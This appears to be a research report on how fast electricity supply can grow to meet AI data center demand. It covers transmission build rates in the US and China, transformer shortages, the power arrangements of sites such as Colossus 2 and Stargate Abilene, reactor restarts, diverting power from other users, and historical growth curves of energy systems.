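The 1990s figure comes from the circuit lengths in *Transmission and Distribution Circuit Miles*, and the 2010s averages come from Americans for a Clean Energy Grid's *Fewer New Miles 2024* (2024). The newest edition of *Fewer New Miles* (Shreve, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reported only 322 miles for 2024. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which collects the data, had by then raised its count for that year to 888 miles. It also raised the 2023 figure from 55 to about 450 miles. The table includes both corrections, which Americans for a Clean Energy Grid (2025) published. The 2025 figure is from Utility Dive.

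The corrections weaken one of the report's arguments. Shreve and colleagues noted that companies had built an average of 534 miles of large gas pipelines a year over five years, compared with 345 miles of high-voltage power lines. They attributed the gap to FERC's authority to approve routes for interstate pipelines, which it lacks for most power lines. With the corrected data, the average for power lines is about 537 miles a year, nearly the same as for pipelines.

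Texas built much of the new transmission in the 2013 peak. The state planned lines to its windy western plains before most of the wind farms existed and spread the cost over all its electricity customers. Grid Strategies' *Fewer New Miles* counts 2,400 miles of these lines between 2010 and 2013. The project took eight years from proposal to completion.

The United States has crews and money for transmission but uses them mostly for small lines and repairs. Utilities spend around $20 billion a year on transmission, twice as much as in 2010, and about 90% of it goes to reliability upgrades and replacing old equipment. The Department of Energy counts 8,700 to 12,500 miles of new, upgraded or rebuilt line each year from 2016 to 2023, including lines of only 69 kV, and about 3,600 miles in 2024. FERC's *2025 State of the Markets* (2026) puts the 2025 total at over 7,000 miles.

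Approvals cause much of the delay in the United States. Regional planners approved Cardinal–Hickory Creek, a 102-mile line between Iowa and Wisconsin, in 2011. Construction began in 2021, after years of permitting and litigation, and finished in 2024. China's Hami–Chongqing line is 14 times as long, but it took about two years to plan and approve and 22 months to build. China's 2021 five-year plan called for studies of the route, construction began in August 2023, and the line opened in June 2025.

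Crews can build a long line quickly because they can work on many parts of it at once. Power Line's *China's SGCC advances UHVDC project, expands UHV substation* (2026) reports that a 135.6 km section of a new line from Gansu to Zhejiang has 273 towers, or about one every half kilometer. At that spacing, Hami–Chongqing would have about 4,500 towers, and crews would have finished an average of seven a day.

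### Carrying 100 average gigawatts over 1,000 km

Suppose a country wants to deliver 100 average gigawatts, slightly more than the growth in world demand in 2025, to users 1,000 km away. If each line can carry 8 GW and is half full on average, the number of lines it needs is

$$\frac{100}{8 \times 0.5} = 25$$

which is 25,000 km of line, ignoring losses of around 5%. At China's recent pace of 3,900 km a year, this would take 6.4 years. China also opened four UHV lines in 2025, and at that rate 25 lines would take a little over six years.

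For the United States, the answer depends on the size of the lines. Grain Belt Express, a planned DC line described in ChinaTalk's *Transmission Dominance with Chinese Characteristics*, would carry 5 GW for 800 miles, but most new American lines are much smaller. Shreve and colleagues estimate that the country needs to build about 5,000 miles of lines a year to expand its grid from 150,000 gigawatt-miles to 2.1 times that by 2050, which implies an average capacity of 1.3 GW per new line.

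| Type of line | Lines needed | Years at record pace | Years at US pace of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese UHV, 8 GW | 25 | 6.4 | – |
| Large American DC, 5 GW | 40 | 6.2 | 28 |
| Average American, 1.3 GW | 154 | 24 | 108 |

The United States built a record 4,000 miles (6,400 km) of transmission lines in 2013. If all of them had been 5 GW lines, the country would have matched China's recent pace. But most were 345 kV lines, which carry less power, so the 24-year estimate is more realistic. Higher voltages would therefore help the United States about as much as building more miles. Planners in the Midwest approved a 765 kV network in December 2024, but it is not due until between 2032 and 2035, according to CSIS's *The Past and Present of Strategic Transmission Expansion* (2024).

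The assumption that lines run at half capacity may be optimistic. When China had 35 UHV lines, they carried 450 TWh a year, an average of 51 GW in total, or about 1.5 GW per line. Many were AC lines that mainly connect neighboring grids, so this average isn't a fair measure of long DC lines. Still, the 25 lines in the example would have to deliver about twice as much as all 35 did.

An electricity supply that doubled in five years would add 540 average gigawatts in its first year. If all of that power had to travel 1,000 km, the lines would take China about 35 years at its recent pace. A fast-growing economy would have to build transmission much faster or put most of its new factories and data centers near its power plants. (Long lines also take energy to make, which matters if an economy has to build its own solar supply.)

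### The transformer shortage

Electricity from a large plant usually passes through several transformers before it reaches a home, so each new gigawatt of generation can require several gigawatts of transformer capacity. In August 2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that American demand for large power transformers had risen by 116% since 2019 and that supply would fall 30% short that year. Prices had risen by 77%. Buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. High-voltage circuit breakers also commonly took two years or more to arrive.

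Transformer demand grew 116% in six years, which is only about 14% a year but was enough to cause a serious shortage. A factory can build a large transformer in months, so much of the wait is time in the queue, as with gas turbines. Manufacturers had little reason to expand while American electricity demand was flat, and they need skilled workers to wind the coils, largely by hand.

Transformer cores also need grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll it into sheets about a quarter of a millimeter thick and heat it so that its crystals line up in one direction. This reduces the energy the core wastes each time the magnetic field reverses, which happens 120 times a second on the American grid. Only Cleveland-Cliffs makes this steel in the United States. It planned to open a transformer factory in West Virginia but dropped the plan in 2025.

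Other companies are expanding. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million factory in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. In 2024, Siemens Energy chose Charlotte, North Carolina, for its first American factory for large transformers and planned to start production there in early 2027. Some of the money has gone to buying existing businesses, which doesn't add capacity by itself. GE Vernova agreed in 2025 to pay about $5.3 billion for the half of the transformer maker Prolec GE that it didn't already own, and in 2026 it announced the purchase of Trench Group, which makes transformer parts.

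China has the world's largest transformer industry, and State Grid's tenders for transformers and other transmission equipment rose by 25% in 2025, to 91.9 billion yuan. American utilities buy few large transformers from China because of tariffs and security concerns, so their shortage is worse than the world's factory capacity alone would imply. New factories seem to take two or three years to build, so transformer output could probably double about as quickly as gas turbine output if buyers guaranteed the orders and steel mills supplied enough steel.

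### Getting more out of existing lines

Utilities can raise a line's capacity by hanging new wires on its existing towers. An ordinary conductor has aluminum strands around a steel core, and it sags as it heats up, which limits how much power it can carry. Newer conductors have a composite core that is lighter and expands much less, so they can hold more aluminum and run hotter. In 2024 Emilia Chojkiewicz and colleagues at Berkeley estimated that such conductors could double a line's capacity with little extra permitting. Elia, Belgium's grid operator, is getting roughly that gain on the main 380 kV lines it has restrung.

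Replacing the wires on existing lines works best on lines of up to about 80 km, because heat usually limits how much power they can carry. Longer AC lines are usually limited by voltage drops and stability, which new wires do little to improve. Rewiring would therefore not remove the need for the 1,000 km lines in the example.

Utilities can also change a line's official limit as the weather changes, which is called dynamic line rating. They traditionally assume a hot day with little wind, but wind cools the wires and lets them carry more. In a federal trial, the Texas utility Oncor found that most of the time its 345 kV lines could carry 6% to 14% more than ratings adjusted for air temperature alone. In Pennsylvania, congestion costs fell by roughly $60 million in the first winter after the utility PPL installed sensors on some busy lines, although cheaper gas probably accounts for part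 of the drop.

The national gains from dynamic line ratings look small. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that these and similar tools could free up between zero and a little over 7 GW by 2030. It forecasts 65 to 130 GW from better rules for connecting plants, including rules that let new plants share grid connections that existing plants don't fully use. These forecasts have wide ranges, but they suggest that using spare capacity at existing connections would add much more capacity than raising each line's rating by a few percent.

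Putting large electricity users next to power plants avoids most of the need for new lines. Aluminum companies did this on the Columbia River in the 1940s, and some data center companies now build their own plants. AI suits this approach because fiber-optic cables can carry its results almost anywhere. Since 2022, China has encouraged companies to put data centers in its western provinces, close to wind and solar farms. RAND estimates that backup generators and plants beside large users could provide another 11 to 106 GW in the United States by 2030.

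## How AI campuses have obtained power since 2024

Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, equivalent to growth of 130% a year. By comparison, US electricity generation grew by 2.8% in 2025.

Epoch AI's latest ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), orders sites by IT power, the power their computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is first with 1,246 MW. Amazon's site for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. The order of the first two is uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, an estimate has only an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

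The record for computing capacity has grown even faster, doubling every seven months by Epoch AI's count. Dividing one annual growth factor by the other gives

$$\frac{2^{12/7}}{2^{12/10}} \approx \frac{3.28}{2.30} \approx 1.43$$

so the record sites have gained about 43% more computing per watt each year.

The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW with cooling and other overhead. In September 2026 it tracked 86 sites, which had an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). If the tracked sites have a similar share of the world's AI power, total AI capacity is now more than 40 GW, up from about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The 30 GW is Epoch AI's estimate of what all the AI chips sold by then would need at full load, including some that weren't yet running. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking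 and cooling.

A single data center starts from a tiny base, as did the small national power systems that grew fastest. At full load, Colossus 2 would use only about 0.3% of American electricity, so doubling it would take less than 2 GW.

The record for power capacity at a single AI campus may not keep doubling every ten months. At that pace it would pass 4,000 MW by the second quarter of 2028, but the largest site Epoch AI expects by then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW. A new site could still surpass Fairwater, since the fastest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years, but construction would have to start soon.

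### Colossus and its gas turbines

Utilities told xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that connecting its first large data center, Colossus 1, to the grid would take years, so xAI brought in mobile gas generators. They reached the site, a former appliance factory in Memphis, in June 2024, and the first computers were running that September, according to *Colossus 1 & 2* by Cleanview, a company that tracks power and data center projects. At the peak, aerial photos showed 35 turbines on the site, compared with 15 in its permit. By May 2026 the grid was supplying 300 MW, most of the site's load, and only 12 turbines remained.

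Colossus 2 is much larger, and in May 2026 it had no utility power. The computers are in Memphis, but the turbines are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI bought the site of an old power plant. Crews began clearing land in February 2025. The first 239 MW of IT power was available by October, and the site had 946 MW by June 2026, at a total cost of $35.8 billion (Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026)). Satellite images from May 2026 show about 59 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW.

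This took less time than China's rules allow for building one 600 MW coal unit. But xAI mostly rented or bought turbines that manufacturers had already made or scheduled, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast anyone could make more.

Mississippi's environmental regulator decided that the turbines didn't need air permits because they were mobile, sitting on trailers, and temporary, with each staying for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. It claimed that 27 of the turbines could together emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. Under federal rules, a plant like this normally needs a full review if it could emit more than 250 tons. On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas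 turbines*).

The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the penalties could reach about $100 million a month. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites, so xAI could afford the fines. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, since xAI has told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them.

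Neighbors of Colossus 1 have reason to object to its turbines. University of Tennessee researchers found that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked nearby after the turbines arrived, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

### Abilene and New Carlisle

Stargate is a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build data centers for OpenAI. Construction at Abilene, its first site, began in the second quarter of 2024. The site uses on-site gas and grid power, including local wind. In April 2026 only about 300 MW was running, half of what Epoch AI had first estimated (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). All 824 MW of planned IT power was in place by November, about two and a half years after construction began, at a cost of $31.2 billion (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 2026). OpenAI dropped plans to expand the site and moved the extra capacity elsewhere,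 and Microsoft took over a 900 MW project next door.

Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, relies on the local utility for power (Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*). Amazon announced the project in April 2024, and by June 2025 it was the largest AI data center in the world by computing capacity. By October 2026 it had cost $39.3 billion (Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*). A utility with enough spare capacity can therefore supply a gigawatt about as quickly as a developer with its own turbines, and the long waits occur where that capacity has run out.

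### On-site generation, planned and running

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 2 GW of on-site gas plants running at data centers worldwide in March 2026 and another 114 GW planned (Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)). By August the planned total had risen to 126 GW, though Fortune (2026) notes that some of these projects are unlikely to be built.

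In *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, Cleanview checked American projects against permits and satellite images. It found 2 GW of generating capacity running at four data centers and expects 3 GW by the end of 2026. The total at the end of 2027 could be from 5 to 13 GW, depending on delays. One project that its developer has called the world's largest private power grid has no tenant, and satellite images showed no noticeable construction there for months.

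SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, is more optimistic. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site power, about 20 GW of them from the second quarter of 2026. They also expect about 3 GW of computing to run on such power by the end of the year. The two firms agree about the present but disagree about how many orders will become working plants.

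Binding orders are better evidence than announcements, but a developer that can't get a permit or a gas pipeline can resell its turbines, and some already do. New Mexico blocked a pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at another Stargate site, and the developers turned to fuel cells. In New Jersey, a 400 MW gas plant for a data center serving Microsoft had difficulty getting its air permit. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that an AI data center's demand can swing sharply within moments, which a small private power system handles less easily than a large grid. Batteries can absorb some of these swings.

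Companies accept this much trouble because a delay can cost them more than a power plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion and that the same gigawatt can bring in $100 billion of AI revenue a year, so a month's delay would cost more than the plant. The revenue estimate is high, and AI companies also have to pay for chips and research. But Anthropic pays $15 billion a year for capacity at Colossus, which would cover a $5 billion plant in four months.

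Developers have also found ways to avoid the wait for large turbines. A Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, for a total of over 2.1 GW. SemiAnalysis counted 22 manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centers in September 2026, up from 12 a year earlier.

### Restarted reactors

Three American nuclear plants that had closed for good are preparing to reopen or have tried to:

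| Plant | Closed | Capacity | Planned restart | Buyer of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | 800 MW | End of 2025 (missed) | Rural electric cooperatives |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 2019 | 835 MW | 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | 615 MW | Early 2029 | Google, mainly |

Palisades was the first plant to attempt a restart. Its owner, Holtec, had bought it to dismantle it. The federal government approved a loan of up to $1.52 billion for the restart, and Michigan contributed $300 million. Regulators cleared the plant to return to operating status in August 2025, and Holtec received fuel that October, but it had to repair damaged steam generator tubes and missed its target of restarting by the end of the year.

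Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner, Constellation, expected the restart to cost $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt. That is less than the $2,400 per kilowatt that NextEra's chief executive quoted for a new gas plant, which would also need gas to run. Constellation first planned to reopen Crane in 2028 and later moved the date up to 2027.

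Restarting a closed reactor takes three or four years, not much less than building a new one in China. In the United States, though, it is still far quicker than building a new one.

The three plants have a combined capacity of 2,250 MW, slightly less than the IT power planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. At a 90% capacity factor, they would supply about 2 GW on average, or 0.4% of American electricity. Few other plants could reopen, because owners have begun dismantling nearly all the other reactors that closed in the past 15 years. The closest to a fourth candidate is a pair of half-built reactors in South Carolina, planned at 2.2 GW, that utilities abandoned in 2017.

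### Taking over power that others used

An AI company can also take over electricity that someone else was using. This can be quick, since the plants and lines already exist, but it adds nothing to the total supply.

Bitcoin miners, which run warehouses of computers that earn cryptocurrency, were early suppliers of powered sites to AI companies. Many had large grid connections that would take an AI company years to get. In 2024 Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, began converting sites for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and the contracts grew to about 590 MW. In October 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of Anthropic's capacity at Lake Mariner in New York from 42 to 210 MW. TeraWulf had mined Bitcoin there, beside a closed coal plant. Converting a mining site still takes work, because AI chips need much more cooling and more reliable power than mining machines.

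In 2024 the EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used 0.6% to 2.3% of American electricity, or about 3 to 10 gigawatts on average. Redirecting all of that power to AI would supply much more than the reactor restarts, but would cover only about a year of growth in AI's electricity demand.

During the West Coast energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, aluminum smelters on the Columbia River shut down and resold cheap federal hydropower for many times what they had paid. Few American smelters are left to do the same. They made about 670,000 tonnes of aluminum in 2024. At 15,000 kWh per tonne, that takes about 10 TWh, or an average of 1.1 gigawatts, which is less than Colossus 2 alone could use.

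Technology companies have also contracted for larger amounts of power from operating nuclear plants. In June 2025 Talen Energy agreed to sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW from its Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, for about $18 billion through 2042. FERC had earlier rejected a plan for Amazon's data center to take more power directly from the plant, after other utilities objected that their customers would bear more of the cost of the grid. Also in June 2025, Meta agreed to buy the output of the 1,121 MW Clinton reactor in Illinois from 2027, when a state subsidy ends. That deal may have increased future supply somewhat, since Clinton had nearly closed in 2017 and might have struggled financially without either the subsidy or Meta's payments.

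Texas now reviews some deals that pair an existing power plant with a large new customer. In May 2026 it approved one between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. If the grid operator runs short of power, the data center must cut its demand or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

### Spare capacity for flexible customers

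Utilities build enough plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so much of their capacity sits idle the rest of the year. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University, examines how much new demand could use this idle capacity. It uses hourly data from 2016 to 2024 for 22 regional systems that serve about 95% of America's peak demand.

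For each system, the researchers added a constant new load *L* to the demand *D* in each hour *t*. Whenever the total exceeded the highest demand the system had already met in that season, *P*, the new customers had to cut back. The share of their annual electricity that they would give up is

$$f = \frac{\sum_t \max(0,\ D_t + L - P)}{8{,}760 \times L}$$

The largest *L* that the United States could add while keeping *f* within 0.25% was 76 GW, rising to 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, though the cuts would be partial and spread over about 85 hours.

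These numbers have been influential, but they are an upper estimate of what the grid could supply now. The study assumed that a system can meet its seasonal peak at any hour of the season, but operators take plants offline for maintenance when demand is low. It also left out transmission limits, so a region might have enough generation but no line to the data center. Other new customers may also claim the spare capacity first.

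Another objection is that data center operators won't accept interruptions. Based on SemiAnalysis's revenue estimate, losing 0.25% of a year's operation would cost $250 million per gigawatt. That is only a twentieth of the cost of an on-site plant, and batteries or backup generators could avoid much of the loss. Ostrovsky says that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. The rules are probably as much of an obstacle as the technology, because many utilities have not offered faster connections to customers who agree to cut back. Some utilities are starting to do so. Google signed flexible-demand agreements with two utilities in 2025, and a Texas law from the same year lets the grid operator cut off large new customers in an emergency.

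In a broader June 2026 study, RAND listed 66 barriers to expanding the American power supply and selected 17 that the federal government could help remove by 2030. Faster permitting could add 16 to 54 GW. With changes to connection rules, better use of power lines, and backup generators, the total gain could be 92 to 297 GW.

Even the low estimate is close to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centers could demand by the end of the decade, but it depends on officials making many reforms quickly and at once. Faster permits, for example, achieve little if finished plants still have to wait for a connection. The high estimate also assumes success in all four areas, and over a third of it comes from backup and on-site plants. Many of these would help mainly in emergencies and wouldn't provide the steady supply that AI would use all year. Part of RAND's total comes from the same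 spare capacity that the Duke study counted, so its estimate can't be added to the Duke study's.

### How many doublings could diversion supply?

Suppose the United States built no new plants and AI simply took a growing share of what the country generates now. If AI uses a share *a* today and could take at most a share *s*, the number of times its use could double is

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{s}{a}\right)$$

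Ostrovsky puts AI at "a few percent" of American electricity use. The table assumes 3%, or about 15 average gigawatts.

| AI's share of present US supply | Average GW | Doublings from today | Additional power taken from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 1.7 | 36 GW |
| 25% | 129 | 3.1 | 114 GW |
| 50% | 258 | 4.1 | 243 GW |

Starting from 2% would add about half a doubling, and starting from 4% would remove slightly less than half a doubling. Data centers' power needs have been doubling roughly every year. At that rate, AI would reach 10% in under two years and 50% in about four. Diverting power to AI can therefore support very fast growth for a short time. After that, AI's electricity use could grow only as fast as the whole power supply.

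The last doubling takes more power from other users than all the earlier ones combined. Reaching 10% would take slightly less electricity than the country uses for lighting. To reach 25%, AI would need almost as much extra power as all of American industry used in 2025, an average of 120 GW. Reaching 50% would take more than all the country's homes use.

AI companies can outbid almost anyone for electricity, so the first users to lose it would probably be factories that need a lot of power and compete with foreign producers, such as smelters and chemical plants. Households are harder to displace because utilities have a legal duty to serve them and because residents vote. A government could override both the market and these protections, as the War Production Board did in the 1940s, but even then American homes kept most of their power. A 10% share of electricity for AI seems achievable through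 markets alone, but 50% is hard to imagine without rationing or a great deal of new supply.

### Prices and politics so far

AI's effect on electricity bills is still disputed. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, cited by Ostrovsky, found that states with growing demand tended to have lower average prices because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025.

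That may be changing in places where spare capacity has run out. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states served by the grid operator PJM, wholesale prices were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Some observers instead blame PJM's demand forecasts. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which has also gained many data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices. Both explanations could be partly right, since PJM buys capacity years ahead and expected data centers can raise prices before they are built.

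Under pressure from the White House, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to pay for new power plants and grid upgrades, according to *AI Data Centers Go Off the Grid*. If they keep the promise, other customers will be better protected from higher bills but will still compete with AI companies for turbines, transformers and gas. The agreement won't settle local fights over noise, pollution and land. Residents are fighting the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. Lordstown, Ohio, where another Stargate site is planned, has banned further data centers.

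## What the records have in common and how AI scenarios compare

Weak demand or falling prices ended most of the great power plant booms before factories and construction crews reached their limits. The table compares the main cases. For French nuclear, American gas, and Chinese wind and solar, the energy column gives what one year's new plants can produce in a full year. For the other cases, it gives the actual rise in output.

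| Case | Capacity added in a year | Energy added | Share of the system's supply | Growth of the whole system | How long the pace lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French nuclear, 1981 | 7.6 GW | 46 TWh | 15% | Just under 5% | 2 years, then about half that pace for 6 | Demand fell short of forecasts |
| Chinese coal, 2006 | 82–99 GW | 339 TWh | 14% | 14.5% | At least 8 years above 40 GW | High coal prices, then slower demand |
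| American gas, 2002 | 57 GW | 175 TWh | 4.5% | About 1% | 3 years at 40 GW or more | Weak demand, dearer gas, nervous banks |
| Chinese wind and solar, 2025 | 435 GW | 560 TWh | 5% | About 5% | 3 years above 290 GW | Solar lost its fixed prices; wind continues |
| United States at war, 1943 | 2.7 GW (planned) | 35 TWh | 15% | 15% | 5 years averaging 11.7% | War production leveled off |
| Soviet Union, 1928–1940 average | 0.8 GW | 3.6 TWh | 21% | 21% | 12 years | German invasion |
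| South Korea, 1980–1990 average | 1.2 GW | 7 TWh | 11% | 11% | 20 years at 9% or more | No sudden end |

The records for gigawatts added per year keep rising, but the records for percentage growth are much older. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) reports that in the 1960s the world installed a coal unit averaging 125 MW roughly every other day, or about 23 GW a year. China alone built around four times that much coal capacity in 2006. Several systems of very different sizes have grown by about 12% a year, a rate that doubles a system in about six years, for five years or more: the United States before the First World War and during the Second, the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and China after 2002. Four cases are too few to establish 12% as a general rule, and the American wartime growth came more from using idle plants than from building new ones. But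 no large system has grown much faster than 12% a year for a whole decade.

### The S-curve and its steepest point

Researchers who look for regularities across many countries usually start with the S-curve. A new technology grows slowly at first, then almost exponentially, and then levels off. The most common version is the logistic curve:

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}, \qquad \text{fastest growth} = \frac{kL}{4}$$

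Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *t*₀ is the moment of fastest growth, when the technology has reached half its ceiling. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/*k* years.

Suppose a source will eventually supply 20% of a country's electricity and *k* is 0.3. Its output grows by about 35% a year at the start. Growth peaks at 0.3 × 20/4, or 1.5 percentage points of supply a year, when the source supplies 10% of the country's electricity. Its share takes about 15 years to rise from 2% to 18%.

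The Gompertz curve is lopsided. It reaches its steepest point earlier, at 37% of the ceiling, and levels off more gradually:

$$y(t) = L\,e^{-e^{-k(t-t_0)}}, \qquad \text{fastest growth} = \frac{kL}{e}$$

With the same ceiling and *k*, growth would peak at 2.2 points a year, when the source supplies 7.4%.

Both curves fit completed growth well but are poor at predicting growth that is still under way. Wilson (2010), in *Growth dynamics of energy technologies*, warns that analysts can't tell a logistic curve from an exponential one using only data from below half the ceiling. When a curve is fitted to a young technology, its ceiling is therefore mostly a guess.

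### Shell's rule of one percent

In 2009, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, who worked on energy scenarios at Shell, looked at the best past efforts to deploy new energy technologies. According to *Growing pains* (2009), a Shell blog post by a colleague, they found that a successful technology takes about 30 years to get from the first pilot plants to 1% of the world's energy, growing by an average of 26% a year. That is a tenfold increase each decade, or a thousandfold over the 30 years.

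After that, growth turns linear, with the technology adding about the same amount each year until it settles at some share of the market. Kramer and Haigh called such patterns laws, which seems too strong a word for patterns seen in a handful of technologies. Still, the rule's prediction is clear enough to test against later data.

### Size and duration

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, asked whether technologies that grow larger also take longer to do it. They fitted logistic curves to the cumulative capacity of eight technologies in the regions that adopted them first: oil refineries, coal, gas and nuclear plants, Danish wind turbines, passenger jets, cars and compact fluorescent bulbs. To compare different eras, they divided each ceiling by the amount of energy the region was using at the point of fastest growth. The result was

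$$\text{relative size} = 25.74\,e^{0.15\,\Delta t}$$

where Δ*t* is the number of years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. A technology that grew for ten years longer ended up about 4.5 times as large. The formula explains 84% of the variation, although with only eight points. Worldwide, the growth period ranged from 19 years for nuclear power to 64 for cars.

The study then compared this pattern with climate scenarios, which looked cautious. Nuclear power, for example, took over 85 years to grow in those scenarios. But the method excludes any technology that is still growing exponentially, so the study left out solar power.

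It can also make a temporary pause in growth look like the end of growth. Gas power in rich countries leveled off in the late 1970s because of the oil shocks, falling demand and US rules against burning gas for electricity. Wilson's working paper treats that plateau as a first ceiling. The United States later dropped the rules, and the boom of 2002 followed.

### Peak growth of wind and solar power

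Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about climate scenarios in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*. They studied the 60 largest electricity markets, which use 95% of the world's electricity. They fitted S-curves for each country where wind or solar had passed 1% of supply, and measured the steepest growth wherever growth had already peaked.

On average, annual growth in onshore wind peaked at 0.8% of national electricity supply, and growth in solar at 0.6%. The group's own summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, reports that Ireland reached 2.6% with wind and Chile 1.8% with solar. Large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar. At least half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C required wind or solar power to grow faster across the world or a continent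 than it had in any large country.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wilson and colleagues compared the total amount of growth with how long it lasted, so a scenario with one very fast decade could still look conservative over a century. Cherp and colleagues measured only the fastest period of growth, and that measure is more relevant to AI scenarios.

They also tested whether latecomers grow faster because they can buy cheaper equipment and copy what worked. Cars followed that pattern. Japan needed under 20 years for growth in car ownership that took the United States over a century, though Japan leveled off at fewer cars per person. Latecomers to solar and wind did not grow faster. The researchers argue that the conditions that delayed a country's start, such as weak institutions or cheap fossil fuel, also slowed its later growth.

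### Emergency growth as an upper case

*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly the world could build electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The estimates come from 10,000 simulations with each of two sets of historical growth rates.

The normal set came from wind and solar capacity, which grew worldwide by an average of 39% a year between 1995 and 2010. For the emergency set, the researchers fitted logistic curves to cases such as American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. Growth in these cases averaged 126% a year, but only American wartime production exceeded 100%. Covid vaccinations also exceeded it, but they grew so fast that the researchers left them out. Emergency growth raised the chance that Europe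 would have 100 GW of electrolyzers by 2030 from 0.2% to 49%.

At 126% a year, output doubles every ten months, close to the pace of the robot economy in AI 2027. This makes the emergency set the best historical support for such scenarios, but the support is limited because 126% is the early growth rate, before a ceiling starts to matter. A country that makes a few thousand planes can also double that number by taking workers, steel and factories from the rest of its economy, whereas an entire economy can't grow that way.

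### Growth in pulses

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the Cherp study, drops the assumption that a country has one peak. Data from more than 200 countries show that many have several bursts of growth, often after a change in policy, with slower years between them. In China, Australia, Greece and the Netherlands, growth after the first burst was faster than before. Estimates of the ceiling *L* change a lot as new data arrive, while estimates of the fastest growth rate stay fairly stable.

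To turn national data into a world forecast, they simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a machine learning model to predict world growth from the early national curves. In a test using data up to 2015, the model predicted that solar would supply 4.8% of the world's electricity in 2023. The true figure was 5.3%. Extending the exponential trend gave 12%, and a simple logistic curve gave 1.5%.

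The median forecast for 2030 is 12.3%, with a 5% chance of more than 18%. The researchers say that their model can't predict sudden breaks from past trends, and machines that build power plants without human labor would be a very large break.

### Has solar broken the ceilings?

Solar has passed the peaks that Cherp and colleagues measured. PV Tech's *Global solar generation met three-quarters of new power demand in 2025* gives increases in world solar output of 331 TWh in 2023, 479 TWh in 2024 and 636 TWh in 2025. These equal 1.1%, 1.5% and 2.0% of world supply. By 2025, solar was growing faster worldwide, relative to supply, than it had in Chile at its peak. China's increase was about 3.2% of its own supply, three times the earlier limit for large countries. However, Cherp and colleagues had described the fastest growth up to that time and had allowed that later countries might exceed it.

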